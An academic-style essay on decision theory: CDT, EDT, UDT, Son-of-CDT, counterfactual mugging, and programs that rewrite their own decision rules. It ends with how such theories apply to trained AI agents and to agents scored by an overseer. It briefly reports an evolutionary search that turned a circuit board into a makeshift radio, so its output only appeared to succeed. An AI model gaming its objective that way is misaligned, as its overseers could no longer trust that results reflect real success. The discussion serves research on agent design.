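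Even if we know exactly what an agent values, we can't say what she should do without a rule that connects her values with her options. Suppose a woman facing two full boxes wants to be a steady person and would give up $5,000 to be one, but isn't sure whether she is. If she leaves the $1,000, she will be 90% confident that she is steady, and if she takes it, she will be 10% confident. Under EDT, leaving the money is worth 0.9 × $5,000 = $4,500 and taking it is worth 0.1 × $5,000 + $1,000 = $1,500, so she should leave it. Under CDT, she should take it, because her character took shape years ago and her chance of being steady is the same whatever she does now.

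We might try giving her a value that mentions the rule itself, so that acting as UDT recommends is worth $5,000 to her. This is different from following UDT. She would leave the $1,000, but if the transparent box held $10,000 she would take it, even though UDT still recommends leaving it.

Perhaps, then, she values acting on UDT above any amount of money. Suppose someone threatens to take away her next ten chances to act on UDT unless she disobeys it once today, and UDT recommends refusing to give in. She should disobey it today if she wants to follow UDT as often as possible over her life, but she should refuse if she wants never to disobey it when making a choice. Either way, she chooses an act using a principle about how to serve her value, and that principle functions as a decision theory.

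Asking an agent what she really prefers doesn't help. Bermúdez considers the view that a person's true preference is the one on which her words and choices agree. If she says she values following UDT but takes both boxes, she has to decide whether to endorse what she said or what she chose. According to Buchak, he objects that she can't decide this until she knows which she truly prefers to endorse, so she can never decide.

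Dreier gave this thought its best-known form in "Humean Doubts about the Practical Justification of Morality" (1997). He considers a rule he calls M/E, which is roughly that if you want something and believe that a certain act will get it, you ought to do that act. Suppose a man with toothache wants the pain to stop and believes that going to the dentist would stop it. He isn't afraid or short of money, but he sees no reason to go. Giving him a second desire, to do whatever gets him what he wants, need not make him go. Going to the dentist would satisfy both desires, but he already fails to act on the first, which he knows how to satisfy, and he could fail to act on the second, or a third, in the same way.

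Dreier modelled his argument on Lewis Carroll's dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise, published in the journal *Mind* in 1895. *Created Already In Motion* quotes its opening. The Tortoise starts with (A), that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B), that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. From these it should follow that (Z) the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles gets him to accept that if A and B are true then Z must be true, but the Tortoise still doesn't accept Z. Achilles can go on adding statements forever, because the Tortoise lacks the step from statements to conclusion, which isn't itself a statement.

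Dreier concludes that M/E has an authority that doesn't depend on any desire, and that without it no desire would give anyone a reason to act. This is a surprising claim to make on behalf of Hume's followers, who usually hold that all our reasons for acting depend on what we want.

His critics mostly accept that M/E can't be just one more desire, but dispute what follows from that. Brunero (2005) draws a more modest conclusion from the regress. He thinks being instrumentally rational involves a commitment to combine willing an end with taking the means to it, and that a commitment to combine things can't itself be one of those things. He denies that this supports *instrumentalism*, the view that taking the means to our ends is all there is to practical rationality. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* describes that view as once common, citing papers by Gauthier and Dreier as examples.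 Brunero seems right, because the regress shows only that M/E isn't a desire, and the same might be true of a norm of fairness or prudence.

A more radical reply is that no norm of this kind exists. *Against All Reason?* argues that an instrumental norm would have to be one that we could reasonably expect people to comply with and that they could also violate. The paper examines several interpretations, including those of Henry Sidgwick, Christine Korsgaard and Hampton, and finds none that meets both conditions. It proposes instead that each desire creates its own requirement. On this view, the man's desire to be rid of his toothache requires him to go to the dentist, and no general norm is needed.

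This works well enough for a man with one desire, but most decisions involve several, along with uncertainty about what will satisfy them. If he is also afraid of the dentist, he has one desire to go and another to stay at home, and it isn't obvious how he gets from separate desires to a choice. A defender of the view could say that he acts on the stronger desire. He would then still choose according to a rule, but the rule would be a fact about how he works, and he would need no reason to follow it.

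Some tendency to take the means to an end may also be part of wanting it, a suggestion that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) reports. If so, we might doubt whether the man with toothache wants the pain to stop at all. But the suggestion has to leave room for people who want things and fail to pursue them, as everyone sometimes does. Buchak has a good answer. She says that to act is to *aim* at taking the means to one's ends, and someone can aim at a thing and miss. On her view, an agent has this aim simply by acting, not because she values it.

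Each of these accounts leaves at least one rule or tendency that is not among the agent's values, so a decision theory can't consist entirely of things the agent values. But M/E is much weaker than a decision theory. It applies when you believe that you will get what you want *by* doing something, and "by" has the same ambiguity as the "if" in the formula for expected utility. A follower of EDT may say that a one-boxer gets her million by taking one box, since that is what people who get the million do, but a follower of CDT says she doesn't, since the money was there before she chose. They will choose differently even if they both fully accept M/E.

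## When an agent would replace its own decision theory

An agent can apply its decision theory to any choice, including whether to keep using that theory. People can act on the answer only to a limited extent, because they can't easily change how they think. A program that can edit its own code doesn't have this difficulty, so the clearest cases involve programs.

### A CDT program edits itself

Suppose a program that follows CDT learns on Monday that it will face Newcomb's problem on Friday. On Wednesday the predictor will read the program's code and forecast its choice with 99% accuracy. The program may edit its code on Monday. It can expect $990,000 if it becomes a one-boxer and $11,000 if it stays as it is. These figures lead an EDT agent to take one box, and here a CDT agent can accept them too, because an edit on Monday affects what the predictor reads on Wednesday. Under CDT, the program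 should therefore edit its code so that it no longer follows CDT.

Now suppose the predictor copied the code on Sunday and will base its forecast on that copy, allowing for any edits the program is likely to make. Nothing the program does on Monday can change the copy, so the usual causal argument for taking the extra $1,000 applies. The program will keep taking both boxes from this predictor, and it will usually find box B empty.

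By CDT's standard, then, the best edit on Monday is to adopt a rule that depends on what the predictor knows. Researchers often call a program with this rule *Son-of-CDT*. Its average winnings from the two predictors are:

| | Predictor uses Sunday's code | Predictor uses Wednesday's code |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, never edited | Takes both boxes, $11,000 | Takes both boxes, $11,000 |
| Son-of-CDT | Takes both boxes, $11,000 | Takes one box, $990,000 |
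| UDT | Takes one box, $990,000 | Takes one box, $990,000 |

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) finds the same pattern when a program plays a game against its own copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Under CDT, the program should edit itself to cooperate before it is copied, because the copy will inherit the edit and both will get 2. Once it has been copied without the edit, both versions will refuse to make it, because neither can affect the other and each gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does.

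The copying doesn't change the program's preferences, but it does change CDT's answer to the question of what would happen if the program made the edit. Soares and Fallenstein call an agent's preferences, together with its way of answering such questions, its *optimization target*. A CDT agent's target shifts as time passes and more of the world moves beyond the agent's influence. At any given time, CDT recommends preventing further shifts, so Son-of-CDT keeps choosing based on the causal relations that held on the Monday of the edit.

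### How Son-of-CDT differs from UDT

In what Soares and Fallenstein call *retro blackmail*, a researcher has a copy of a wealthy trading program's original code. He can release a virus that will cost him and the program $150 million each unless the program pays him $100 million. He dislikes risk, so he will release it only if he is confident that the program will pay. After he gets the copy, but before he decides, the program can edit itself so that it will never pay.

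A UDT program makes the edit. The researcher is working out what its algorithm would do, so if the algorithm makes the edit, he will discover this and not release the virus. A CDT program refuses to make the edit because it reasons that his forecast doesn't depend on anything it does now. If he is going to release the virus, the edit will turn a loss of $100 million into a loss of $150 million, and otherwise the edit will gain nothing. If the program is certain that he will release the virus, it would even pay $49 million to avoid the edit. Son-of-CDT is equally vulnerable, because the original code predates it.

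Soares and Fallenstein trace the difference to two ideas in UDT. The first is to choose a policy and then act on it, whereas CDT chooses each act based on what the agent has just observed. A version of CDT that chose policies would refuse to pay an ordinary blackmailer, who reads the program's current code. But it would still pay the one with the old copy, because it would assess each policy by its causal effects. UDT's second idea is to consider what follows if the *algorithm* gives a certain output, wherever anyone runs it or reasons about it.

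Son-of-CDT is the best successor by a CDT agent's own standard, so she can accept the argument that if we trust CDT to make choices, we should also trust its choice of a successor. But Son-of-CDT is hard to defend to anyone else. It treats a predictor who acts on Sunday differently from one who acts on Wednesday only because the program happened to choose its successor on Monday. Another CDT program that chose on Thursday would end up with a different rule, although both programs began with the same theory and values.

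Son-of-CDT and UDT are more alike when a program gains computing power over time. Suppose a small program can't yet calculate the millionth digit of π, and must decide what a more powerful version of itself will do after calculating it. The later version is a successor that the small program designed, and it is updateless about the digit because it follows a plan made without knowing it. But if the small program compared plans only by their causal effects, its successor will take both boxes from a predictor that has an old copy of the code. Choosing when to plan is also difficult, because a program that plans after very little thought may plan badly, while one that thinks for longer may learn facts that it would have done better to ignore.

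### Judging policies from initial beliefs

An agent doesn't have to wait for a chance to edit itself. It could follow a rule that always recommends what it would have wanted to commit itself to. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, proposes such a rule, *cohesive decision theory*. It evaluates *comprehensive strategies*, which assign an act to every decision problem the agent could ever face:

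CoEU(CS) = Σᵢ ic(wᵢ : CS) × iu(wᵢ)

CS is a strategy, and w₁, w₂ and so on are the ways the world might be. The agent's initial utility for wᵢ is iu(wᵢ), and her initial probability for wᵢ if she follows CS is ic(wᵢ : CS). The colon means "if", and Meacham allows it to be read either causally or evidentially. The agent finds the strategy with the highest total and does what it prescribes for the problem she faces.

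On the evidential reading, she leaves the $1,000 in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, as FDT and UDT agents do. Unlike McClennen's resolute planner, she doesn't need a warning or special strength of will, because she can apply the rule when she faces the choice.

Dai had described a similar method for programs in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). A program receives an input X, which contains all its memories and observations, and must choose an output Y. For each possible output, it works out how the things it cares about would probably turn out, and it picks the output with the highest expected utility. Unlike an ordinary agent, it doesn't first use X to rule out possibilities.

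This version chose only the output for the input the program had actually received, which isn't enough when copies of a program need to do different things. Suppose one copy sees the number 1 and another sees the number 2, and they win a prize only if one answers "A" and the other "B". If each considers only its own answer, it has to guess what the other will say. A program that chooses a whole policy can decide to answer "A" on seeing 1 and "B" on seeing 2. Dai moved to choosing whole policies in 2010, and McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula:

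EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) × U(E)

Here f is a policy, E is a complete history of everything the program cares about, U(E) is that history's utility, and M(f, E) is how likely the history is if the program implements f. The program finds the best policy, f\*, and outputs f\*(X) when it receives X.

This matches Meacham's formula term by term, except for the meaning of "if". In UDT, M must cover the logical consequences of a policy, such as what a predictor would conclude by running different code that always gives the same answers as the agent's. Dai assumed that the program had a "mathematical intuition" to supply these figures, and called reasoning under this kind of uncertainty an open problem.

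Soares and Fallenstein show why this is difficult, using a version of UDT that evaluates policies by searching for proofs about what would follow from them. Suppose it has to find the best policy for a simple program. Outputting "High" would give a payoff of 3, "Med" 2 and "Low" 1, but the program's code makes it always output "Low". It can therefore be proved that the program doesn't output "Med". In formal logic, anything follows from a false statement, so there is also a proof that if the program outputs "Med", the payoff is 3. The search may then pick "Med" as the best policy, although "High" would give a higher payoff.

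Neither formula prevents an agent from learning. Her policy can be to carry an umbrella if she hears that it will rain. In Dai's example, a program must state the probability that each ball drawn from an urn will be red. The urn starts with five red balls and five white ones. The best policy is to state 0.5 for the first ball and, if that ball is red, 4/9 for the second, just as an agent who updates her beliefs would.

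Meacham also has to specify which beliefs are the initial ones. The first beliefs a person had seem an arbitrary choice. Meacham prefers the beliefs she ought to have if she had no evidence at all, which philosophers call *ur-priors*. Greene objects that this makes the theory's advice depend on a question that seems to have no answer. He thinks we should read the colon causally, since on the evidential reading the theory tells Susan not to smoke. But on the causal reading, the best strategy for Newcomb's problem depends on whether the prediction has already happened. Suppose the predictor makes it at noon on 1 July 2017. An agent with no evidence doesn't know the date, so she has to ask how likely it is that she is living before then.

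With a nearly perfect predictor, a one-boxing strategy gains her $999,000 if the prediction hasn't been made yet and loses her $1,000 if it has. So she should one-box if the probability that it hasn't been made is more than about 0.001. If the transparent box held $500,000, the probability would have to be more than 0.5. Greene doubts that she could get such a probability from her ur-priors. Even if she could, he says, she would sometimes two-box in cases where people who follow a one-boxing theory do better. He thinks FDT might solve this problem, among others.

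### After the coin has landed

In the full-box case, a cohesive agent gives up $1,000 but usually leaves with a million. The coin-toss game called *counterfactual mugging* offers her no such consolation. In the original post, *Counterfactual Mugging*, a fair coin has landed tails and the predictor asks you for $100. On heads he would have given you $10,000, but only if he expected you to pay on tails. Before the toss, the two policies are worth:

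Pay on tails: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

Refuse on tails: $0

You have now seen the coin, and paying will leave you $100 poorer. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that EDT and CDT agents both refuse to pay at this point, although before the toss they would have seen the value of agreeing to. A CDT program that could edit itself before the toss would make itself pay, as long as the predictor was going to examine the edited code. A UDT agent pays without any prior arrangement.

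Paying no longer seems to be a means to anything she wants. If she wants money for herself, paying can't get her the $10,000, because the coin didn't land heads. If she had placed a bet before the toss, she would owe the $100 and might have reasons to pay it. But she never agreed to anything. UDT tells her to act as if she had placed every bet that would have looked good given her prior beliefs.

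Vladimir Nesov, who introduced the case in 2009, saw that it raises a problem for the slogan that rational agents should win. LessWrong reports his suggestion that the slogan might tell us not to pay, as well as Yudkowsky's argument that most people would pay if the predictor were a regular part of life. Over 100 tosses, someone who always pays can expect about 50 × $10,000 − 50 × $100 = $495,000, which seems a good reason to be someone who pays. If the predictor learns from her behavior, she also has an ordinary reason to pay today, since she will want him to expect payment next time. But that reason disappears if he will never come back.

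*Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes cases by who benefits. In some, the agent who follows the earlier plan is better off herself. In counterfactual mugging, the benefit goes only to a version of her in a situation she knows isn't real, so whether paying increases expected value depends on which beliefs she uses to calculate it. An agent could consistently follow earlier plans in the first kind of case and refuse to in the second.

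In a symmetrical version of the game, the person who pays also gets the benefit. Whichever way the coin lands, the predictor asks for $100, and he then hands over $10,000 if he thinks you would also have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who always pays is certain to gain $9,900, while someone who never pays gets nothing. This is a stronger case for paying than the original game, because nobody has to lose money for the sake of a coin result that didn't happen. A CDT agent can still say that paying $100 doesn't cause her to receive the $10,000, since that depends on what the predictor thinks she would have done had the coin landed the other way. But she would certainly want to be someone who pays.

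In the original game, an agent may also have different ends. Dai's program has preferences about how whole computations go, and he describes the mugging as a computation that runs once for each side of the coin. The program starts with $100 in each run. If it pays, it ends with $0 in one and $10,100 in the other, an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it ends with $100 in both. For a program that cares about this average, the other run matters just as much after it sees the coin, so paying is a means to an end it still has. But these preferences alone don't lead it to pay, because the payment in one run doesn't cause the prediction in the other. A program with the same preferences that considered only causal effects would keep its $100.

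Paying could also be seen as a way of cooperating with your past self. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* argues that this makes the advice to pay less strange, because we no longer have to present it as a theory of rational choice. On this view, the woman who pays resembles someone who keeps a promise because she thinks she should. She may be right to pay, but she is not paying the $100 in order to get something else.

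Meacham considers a similar complaint about cohesive theory, that an agent should do what seems reasonable given her current beliefs. He replies that if "reasonable" means having the highest expected utility by ordinary standards, the complaint assumes that the ordinary theory is correct. He thinks we are justified in believing a cohesive theory to the extent that it gives intuitively correct advice. This reply doesn't claim that the agent gains anything by paying. But some of the theory's advice is unattractive. Meacham imagines an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere at the local bar but expects to drink if she goes. The theory tells her to go, because going and staying sober is the best strategy.

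Even people who want to pay have to worry about how much that choice depends on their prior beliefs. In a comment on *Counterfactual Mugging*, a reader invented "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who *would not* have paid the original predictor. Suppose you are about to open a box that contains No-mega with probability p, and otherwise contains the original predictor with his coin. The expected value of being a payer is (1 − p) × $4,950, and that of being a refuser is p × $10,000, so you should be a payer only if p is less than about 0.33. Two updateless agents whose initial values of p fall on opposite sides of 0.33 will disagree about paying, even after both have seen that the box contained the original predictor and the coin landed tails.

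### Binding oneself and choosing

Updateless agents take the actions that other agents would have bound themselves to take, and they do so without being bound. Defenders of the standard theories often say that the theories are fine and that the trouble comes from agents' inability to bind themselves. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne made this argument in 2004, using a case without a predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time over two minutes. The first piece is half the apple, the second is a quarter, and so on. Eve values each piece in proportion to its size, and the whole apple is worth 1 to her. If she takes infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, and expulsion is worth −10 to her.

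Each time, Eve reasons that one more piece can't make the difference between a finite number and an infinite number, so she should take it. She takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, when she could have had 0 by refusing every piece, or almost 1 by taking only the first hundred. If she could bind herself at the start to stop after a hundred, CDT and EDT would both permit it. Arntzenius and his co-authors conclude that "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind", and that the theories are not at fault.

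Meacham distinguishes two possible meanings of "binding". One is having an extra option, such as a button that makes you stop after a hundred pieces. The other is having enough willpower to stick to any plan you make. Only the extra option helps an agent who follows CDT. Willpower would let Eve carry out a plan to refuse the next piece when CDT requires her to take it, but then she would no longer be following CDT.

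He then argues that the extra option doesn't excuse the theory, because an Eve who has the button faces a different decision problem. He compares her case to that of the man trying to avoid Death, who would have a better chance with a coin that Death can't predict. We still want to know what he should do without one. If *every* theory led to disaster when binding was impossible, we couldn't blame CDT in particular. But cohesive theory allows an agent to stop taking the apple even without a button.

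Greene makes a similar point about Eve, but adds that someone who cares only about the effects of single acts has nothing to explain. Each piece improves Eve's position, given what she does about the others, so such a person should accept that a series of good choices can lead to disaster.

The difference between binding and choosing also explains why Son-of-CDT doesn't show that one-boxing is rational. As with Parfit's drug, a defender of CDT can approve of Monday's edit and still call Friday's one-boxing a mistake. Meacham challenges her on a different point by asking what she would say to an agent who reaches Friday unedited and can see that people who reason differently are usually richer.

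Binding also doesn't help a CDT agent if the predictor made its forecast before she was born. Meacham notes that an EDT agent who learns of the prediction but not its result would still one-box, and would usually end up rich. So one-boxers could still ask CDT agents why they aren't rich, even if we ignored every bad result that binding could prevent.

### Whether a theory should endorse itself

In 1982, the philosopher Brian Skyrms asked when a decision theory would recommend itself for a whole series of decisions. Meacham calls a theory *self-recommending*, relative to an agent's beliefs and values, if it ranks the way its followers behave among the best ways to behave. Failing this test seems bad for a theory, but some failures are harmless. Someone who knows that a coin landed heads, and that she will soon forget this, would like to make her later self bet on heads whatever she then believes.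 Someone who expects to become greedy would like to make her later self act on her present values. These agents distrust their future beliefs and desires, so their wish to interfere isn't evidence about their decision theory.

Meacham therefore looks only at agents who will learn from evidence in the standard way, keep the same values and almost certainly follow their theory. CDT still fails with Satan's apple, and EDT fails with transparent boxes and in a betting case from Arntzenius. In that case, the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells the agent whether she will win it.

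If an EDT agent hears that she will win her bet, she bets on the Red Sox because she prefers winning $2 to winning $1. If she hears that she will lose, she still bets on the Red Sox because she prefers losing $1 to losing $2. Over ten games she can expect one win and nine losses, leaving her $7 down. A CDT agent ignores the announcement, backs the Yankees every time and can expect to be $7 up. Before the first announcement, the EDT agent would willingly bind herself to back the Yankees every time.

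The fact that CDT and EDT sometimes recommend their own replacement isn't enough to show that they are false, because every sensible theory does so in some possible case. For example, if a rich eccentric offered a fortune to anyone who rewrote herself to choose by the position of the stars, a UDT agent might well accept. So the test, like Greene's, has to exclude rewards for holding a particular theory but keep Newcomb's problem.

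A CDT agent can say that her theory gives different advice on Monday and Friday because she can affect the forecast only on Monday. Soares and Fallenstein regard this as a defect, since her values haven't changed and she knew on Monday what Friday would be like. Meacham counts it as a mark against a theory, to be weighed with other considerations. His view seems more reasonable, because the conflict isn't a contradiction, though it is a real drawback for anyone who thinks a theory should guide a whole life.

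An agent's willingness to keep its decision theory is even weaker evidence that the theory is correct. An agent using UDT judges both later acts and possible replacements for UDT by which policy looks best from the same prior beliefs, so it has little reason to want a replacement that behaves differently. This follows from how UDT works, and a badly chosen theory could share the feature. Of the two agents who disagreed about No-mega, the one who thinks it has a 20% chance of being in the box becomes a payer, and the one who thinks it has a 50% chance becomes a refuser. Each endorses the way it chooses, so if self-endorsement proved a theory correct, both would be right.

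A theory can also endorse itself and still do badly. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which a human and a UDT program each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The human doesn't know how UDT works but has heard that the program is a powerful predictor, so he writes 9 and expects it to adjust. The program predicts this and writes 1. Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that the better predictor does worse. But if the human would have written 9 regardless of the program's code, the program could not have earned more by rewriting itself.

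Self-endorsement helps us predict what an agent that can modify itself will be like later. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski studies which properties such agents would keep, and sketches results for several versions of UDT. But the fact that an agent would keep a property doesn't show that the property is good.

If an agent treats her decision theory as a tool, the theory she would choose depends heavily on the one she starts with. If she starts with CDT, she would find Son-of-CDT the most useful theory to adopt. She has no causal reason to adopt UDT instead, because the extra money it would bring depends on predictions she can no longer influence. If she starts with UDT, she has no reason to switch to Son-of-CDT, since she would expect to lose that money. In either case she can defend her choice by its results, but her defense relies on the view she already holds about which results her choice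 can bring about.

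## Which decision theory to build into artificial agents

Whoever writes or trains a program picks its initial decision theory because of what she expects the program to do. Her choice is therefore instrumental, even if she believes that the correct decision theory is a basic norm. Similarly, a mathematician may think that arithmetic is true regardless of how people use it, but still judge a calculator by whether it gives the right answers quickly enough.

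The designer can't test for every effect she cares about. Soares and Fallenstein mention a 2002 experiment in which an evolutionary search was supposed to produce an oscillating circuit. Instead, the search turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio, which amplified signals from nearby computers. Anyone who looked only at the output would have thought the search had succeeded. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that designers of very capable systems need to understand why a decision procedure should choose well in unforeseen situations.

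Some of the strange cases philosophers discuss are also ordinary for software. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, points out that successful software normally runs as many copies, and that Newcomb's problem is easy to set up for an agent whose code can be copied. An agent's own programmers may also be able to predict it. Suppose they can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them, and they do whatever they expect it to do. The agent gets 2 if both sides cooperate, 1 if both defect, 3 if only it defects, and 0 if only it cooperates. Cooperating then yields 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 on average, and defecting yields 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2.

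A CDT agent can lose money by trading with someone who predicts its choices. Suppose a seller offers two closed boxes at $1 each, and the agent may buy at most one. The seller has put $3 in each box that she expected the agent not to buy, and her forecasts are right 75% of the time. At least one box must hold $3, so the agent must give one of them at least a 50% chance of holding the money. That box seems worth at least $1.50, so under CDT the agent buys it. But the box it buys is empty 75% of the time, so it is worth 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average, and the agent loses an average of 25 cents per purchase.

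### Whether believers in CDT should build CDT agents

In the 2019 exchange in which Garfinkel separated claims about rational choice from procedures, Buck Shlegeris, then at MIRI, said that Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, thought philosophers and AI researchers mostly disagree about which questions decision theory should answer. According to Shlegeris, Christiano also thought updateless theories are obviously more suitable for building AI than CDT or EDT. Shlegeris wondered whether this view was too charitable to the philosophers, and wanted to know whether sceptics about updateless theories would agree that nobody should build a CDT agent.

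They can usually agree, as Garfinkel did. But timing matters for a designer who accepts CDT, just as it did for the program that edited itself. She will want a one-boxing program only if the predictor has not yet examined the code, and she will want agents that cooperate with their copies only if she has not yet copied them.

Designers may also disagree when their own choices are correlated. Suppose two companies each build a bargaining agent, the agents can't read each other's code, and the payoffs are the same as in the case of the programmers. The two designers studied the same textbooks and will probably settle on the same design. A designer who accepts CDT builds an agent that defects, because her code has no effect on the other company's agent, while one who accepts EDT treats her decision as evidence about the other designer's and builds an agent that cooperates. If the agents could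 read each other's code, each designer's choice would affect how the other agent behaved, and a designer who accepts either theory might favour an agent that cooperates with others like it.

So accepting CDT as a criterion can still influence what a designer builds, but preferring an updateless theory doesn't tell her how to write the program. The philosopher Hilary Greaves has said that FDT and UDT are described less precisely in the literature than CDT and EDT, so it is unclear whether they are real competitors yet. The MIRI side of the exchange said that it studied decision theory because the odd advice of CDT and EDT suggested that people didn't yet understand how good decision-making works, and that its main worry had never been that someone would install CDT by mistake.

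### Judging a program on its hardware

Soares and Fallenstein want a procedure that identifies the best decision, and they accept that no computer could run it. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian had proposed a standard for programs that computers can run in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They call a program *bounded-optimal* if no other program that fits on the same machine would do better in the environment where the machine will work:

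best program = the program *l*, among those that machine M can run, for which V(*l*, M, E, U) is highest

Here E is the class of environments, U is the measure of success, and V is the expected success of running *l* on M in those environments.

One of their illustrations is a mail-sorting machine, and invented figures show how the standard works. One letter arrives each second. A careful program correctly sorts 99% of the letters it reads but needs two seconds for each, so it misses every other letter and gets 49.5 out of 100 right. A hasty program needs one second per letter and correctly sorts 90%, so it gets 90 out of 100 right. The hasty program is better on this machine, but the careful one would be better on a machine twice as fast.

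The hasty program misdirects some letters that it would have sorted correctly if it had run for another second. Railton, who thought that Juan had the best character but still acted wrongly in visiting his wife, would want to judge each of those mistakes separately from the program. Russell and Subramanian's standard applies only to the program as a whole. A designer can usually judge only the whole program too, since she can't install its good decisions without its bad ones.

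This suits engineering better than asking whether each act maximizes expected utility, but CDT and EDT still disagree. V measures how well a program *would* do. If a predictor will read the program, comparing two programs means comparing how the predictor would respond to each, and the one-boxing program does better. But if the predictor based its forecast on the designer's notebooks before she wrote any code, we again have to decide whether to hold the forecast fixed.

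### Decision theories that arise from training

Designers today train most capable systems instead of writing out their decision rules. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), a program tries different acts and receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. A designer who never thinks about Newcomb's problem may still produce a program that responds to it in a definite way.

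Oesterheld (2018) shows in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* that the simplest kind of learning leads to EDT. The learner follows what psychologists call the law of effect, repeating whatever acts were followed by high rewards in similar problems. Suppose it has played Newcomb's problem many times against a predictor that forecasts each act with 99% accuracy. It has averaged $990,000 after taking one box and $11,000 after taking both, so it takes one box. These averages estimate the expected payoffs that an EDT agent calculates. The learner never has to consider what would have happened if it had chosen differently, which it could not learn from experience.

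Oesterheld says the result is trivial to prove, but it makes EDT look less exotic. In an early experiment consistent with this result, *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, Mayer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) ran basic learning programs on versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. The programs learned whichever acts had the highest expected reward, and the researchers concluded that a designer shapes such an agent mainly by choosing what to reward and how.

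Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, reach a different result by changing what the environment responds to. They begin with a trial in which a self-driving car decides at random each morning whether to drive carefully. Other drivers can't tell what it has decided, and the trial may show that careful driving is well worth the extra time. But once people know that these cars always drive carefully, they start cutting in front of them. How well careful driving works on a given day therefore depends on how often the car drives that way.

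In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor therefore responds to the learner's policy, meaning its probability of taking one box. Call this probability p. With probability p, the opaque box holds 10, and otherwise it is empty. The transparent box always holds 5. The two acts then have these expected rewards:

One box: 10p

Both boxes: 10p + 5

The learners that Bell and colleagues study keep a running estimate of how much reward each act brings. If a learner takes one box with probability p, taking one box brings an average of 10p and taking both brings 10p + 5. Taking both brings 5 more whatever p is, so the learner gradually moves towards taking both. But the policy's average reward is p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p, which falls from 10 when the learner always takes one box to 5, the lowest of any policy, when it always takes both.

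Bell and colleagues prove that whenever such a learner keeps trying every act and its policy converges, the policy must be *ratifiable* in a sense close to Jeffrey's, meaning that it uses only acts that do best given that the agent has that policy. This condition excludes the best policy in Newcomb's problem but allows it in other problems. For example, when Death predicts which of two cities a traveller will go to, choosing each city half the time is both the best policy and the only ratifiable one.

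Some learners never settle on a policy. One common design takes the act with the highest current estimate except when it occasionally explores, so it can't choose both cities equally often. Another design mixes its acts more gradually. In a version of the problem where dying in one of the cities is a little less bad, this design was tested too. If it reduced its exploration slowly enough, it usually found the best policy, which was to go to that city two thirds of the time. Bell and colleagues also tried rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who uses the learner's own probabilities, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth −10. The learners kept drifting between rock, paper and scissors, though the researchers could not prove that the drifting would never stop.

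This is consistent with Oesterheld's result, because his learner and theirs estimate different things. A learner that scores whole policies finds that one-boxing policies bring more reward. A learner that scores single acts also finds that one-boxing brings more reward if the predictor forecasts each act with a fixed accuracy. But if the predictor knows only the probability of each act, this learner starts to behave like a CDT agent, because the act it happens to draw carries no further information about what is in the box.

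A reader of a post by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, gives a similar explanation of why ordinary RL seems to encourage CDT. Once the policy is fixed, the learner's acts are random, so the only things in the environment that vary with them are their effects. The reader doubts that this connection with CDT is deep, and the doubt seems reasonable. If two copies of a learner drew their random choices from the same source, they would always act alike, and each would learn that when it cooperates, the other does too.

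A designer who wants one-boxing could therefore have her program evaluate whole policies. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites Bell and colleagues' result as a reason to do this, and builds a small agent that plans for the worst case among the hypotheses it considers possible. Its tests cover only simple problems in which nothing carries over from one choice to the next. Bell and colleagues think learners for real situations will more likely extend today's act-scoring methods, because those methods are well developed and most of what a self-driving car encounters doesn't depend on its policy.

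### The overseer's theory and the agent's

Training can introduce a second decision theory without anyone noticing. Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that wants only a high score from an overseer, who may be a person or a program. The overseer scores each act by estimating how much good it did, and must use some form of expected utility to do so. The agent also uses some form of expected utility to choose the act that will score highest. If one follows CDT and the other EDT, we need to know which theory will determine what the agent does.

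Which decision theory to build into an artificial agent depends on what its overseer can see. Suppose the agent faces Newcomb's problem with a 90% accurate predictor. In one version, the overseer counts the money before scoring the agent. In another, someone invests the money out of sight, so the overseer knows only which boxes the agent took.

| | Overseer sees the money | Overseer sees only the choice |
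|---|---|---|
| CDT agent, EDT overseer | Takes both boxes | Takes one box |
| EDT agent, CDT overseer | Takes one box | Takes both boxes |

In Newcomb's problem, if the overseer sees how much money the agent receives, the score rises with the amount, and the agent uses its own decision theory to try to get more. An EDT overseer who sees only the agent's choice gives a score of 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both. Because the agent's choice causes the score, even a CDT agent takes one box.

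After the agent has taken one box, an overseer who accepts CDT agrees that the box was probably full and that $900,000 is the most accurate estimate of what the agent won. But basing the agent's score on that estimate will encourage one-boxing. To get the agent to take both boxes, as CDT recommends, she has to base her scores on estimates that she believes are wrong.

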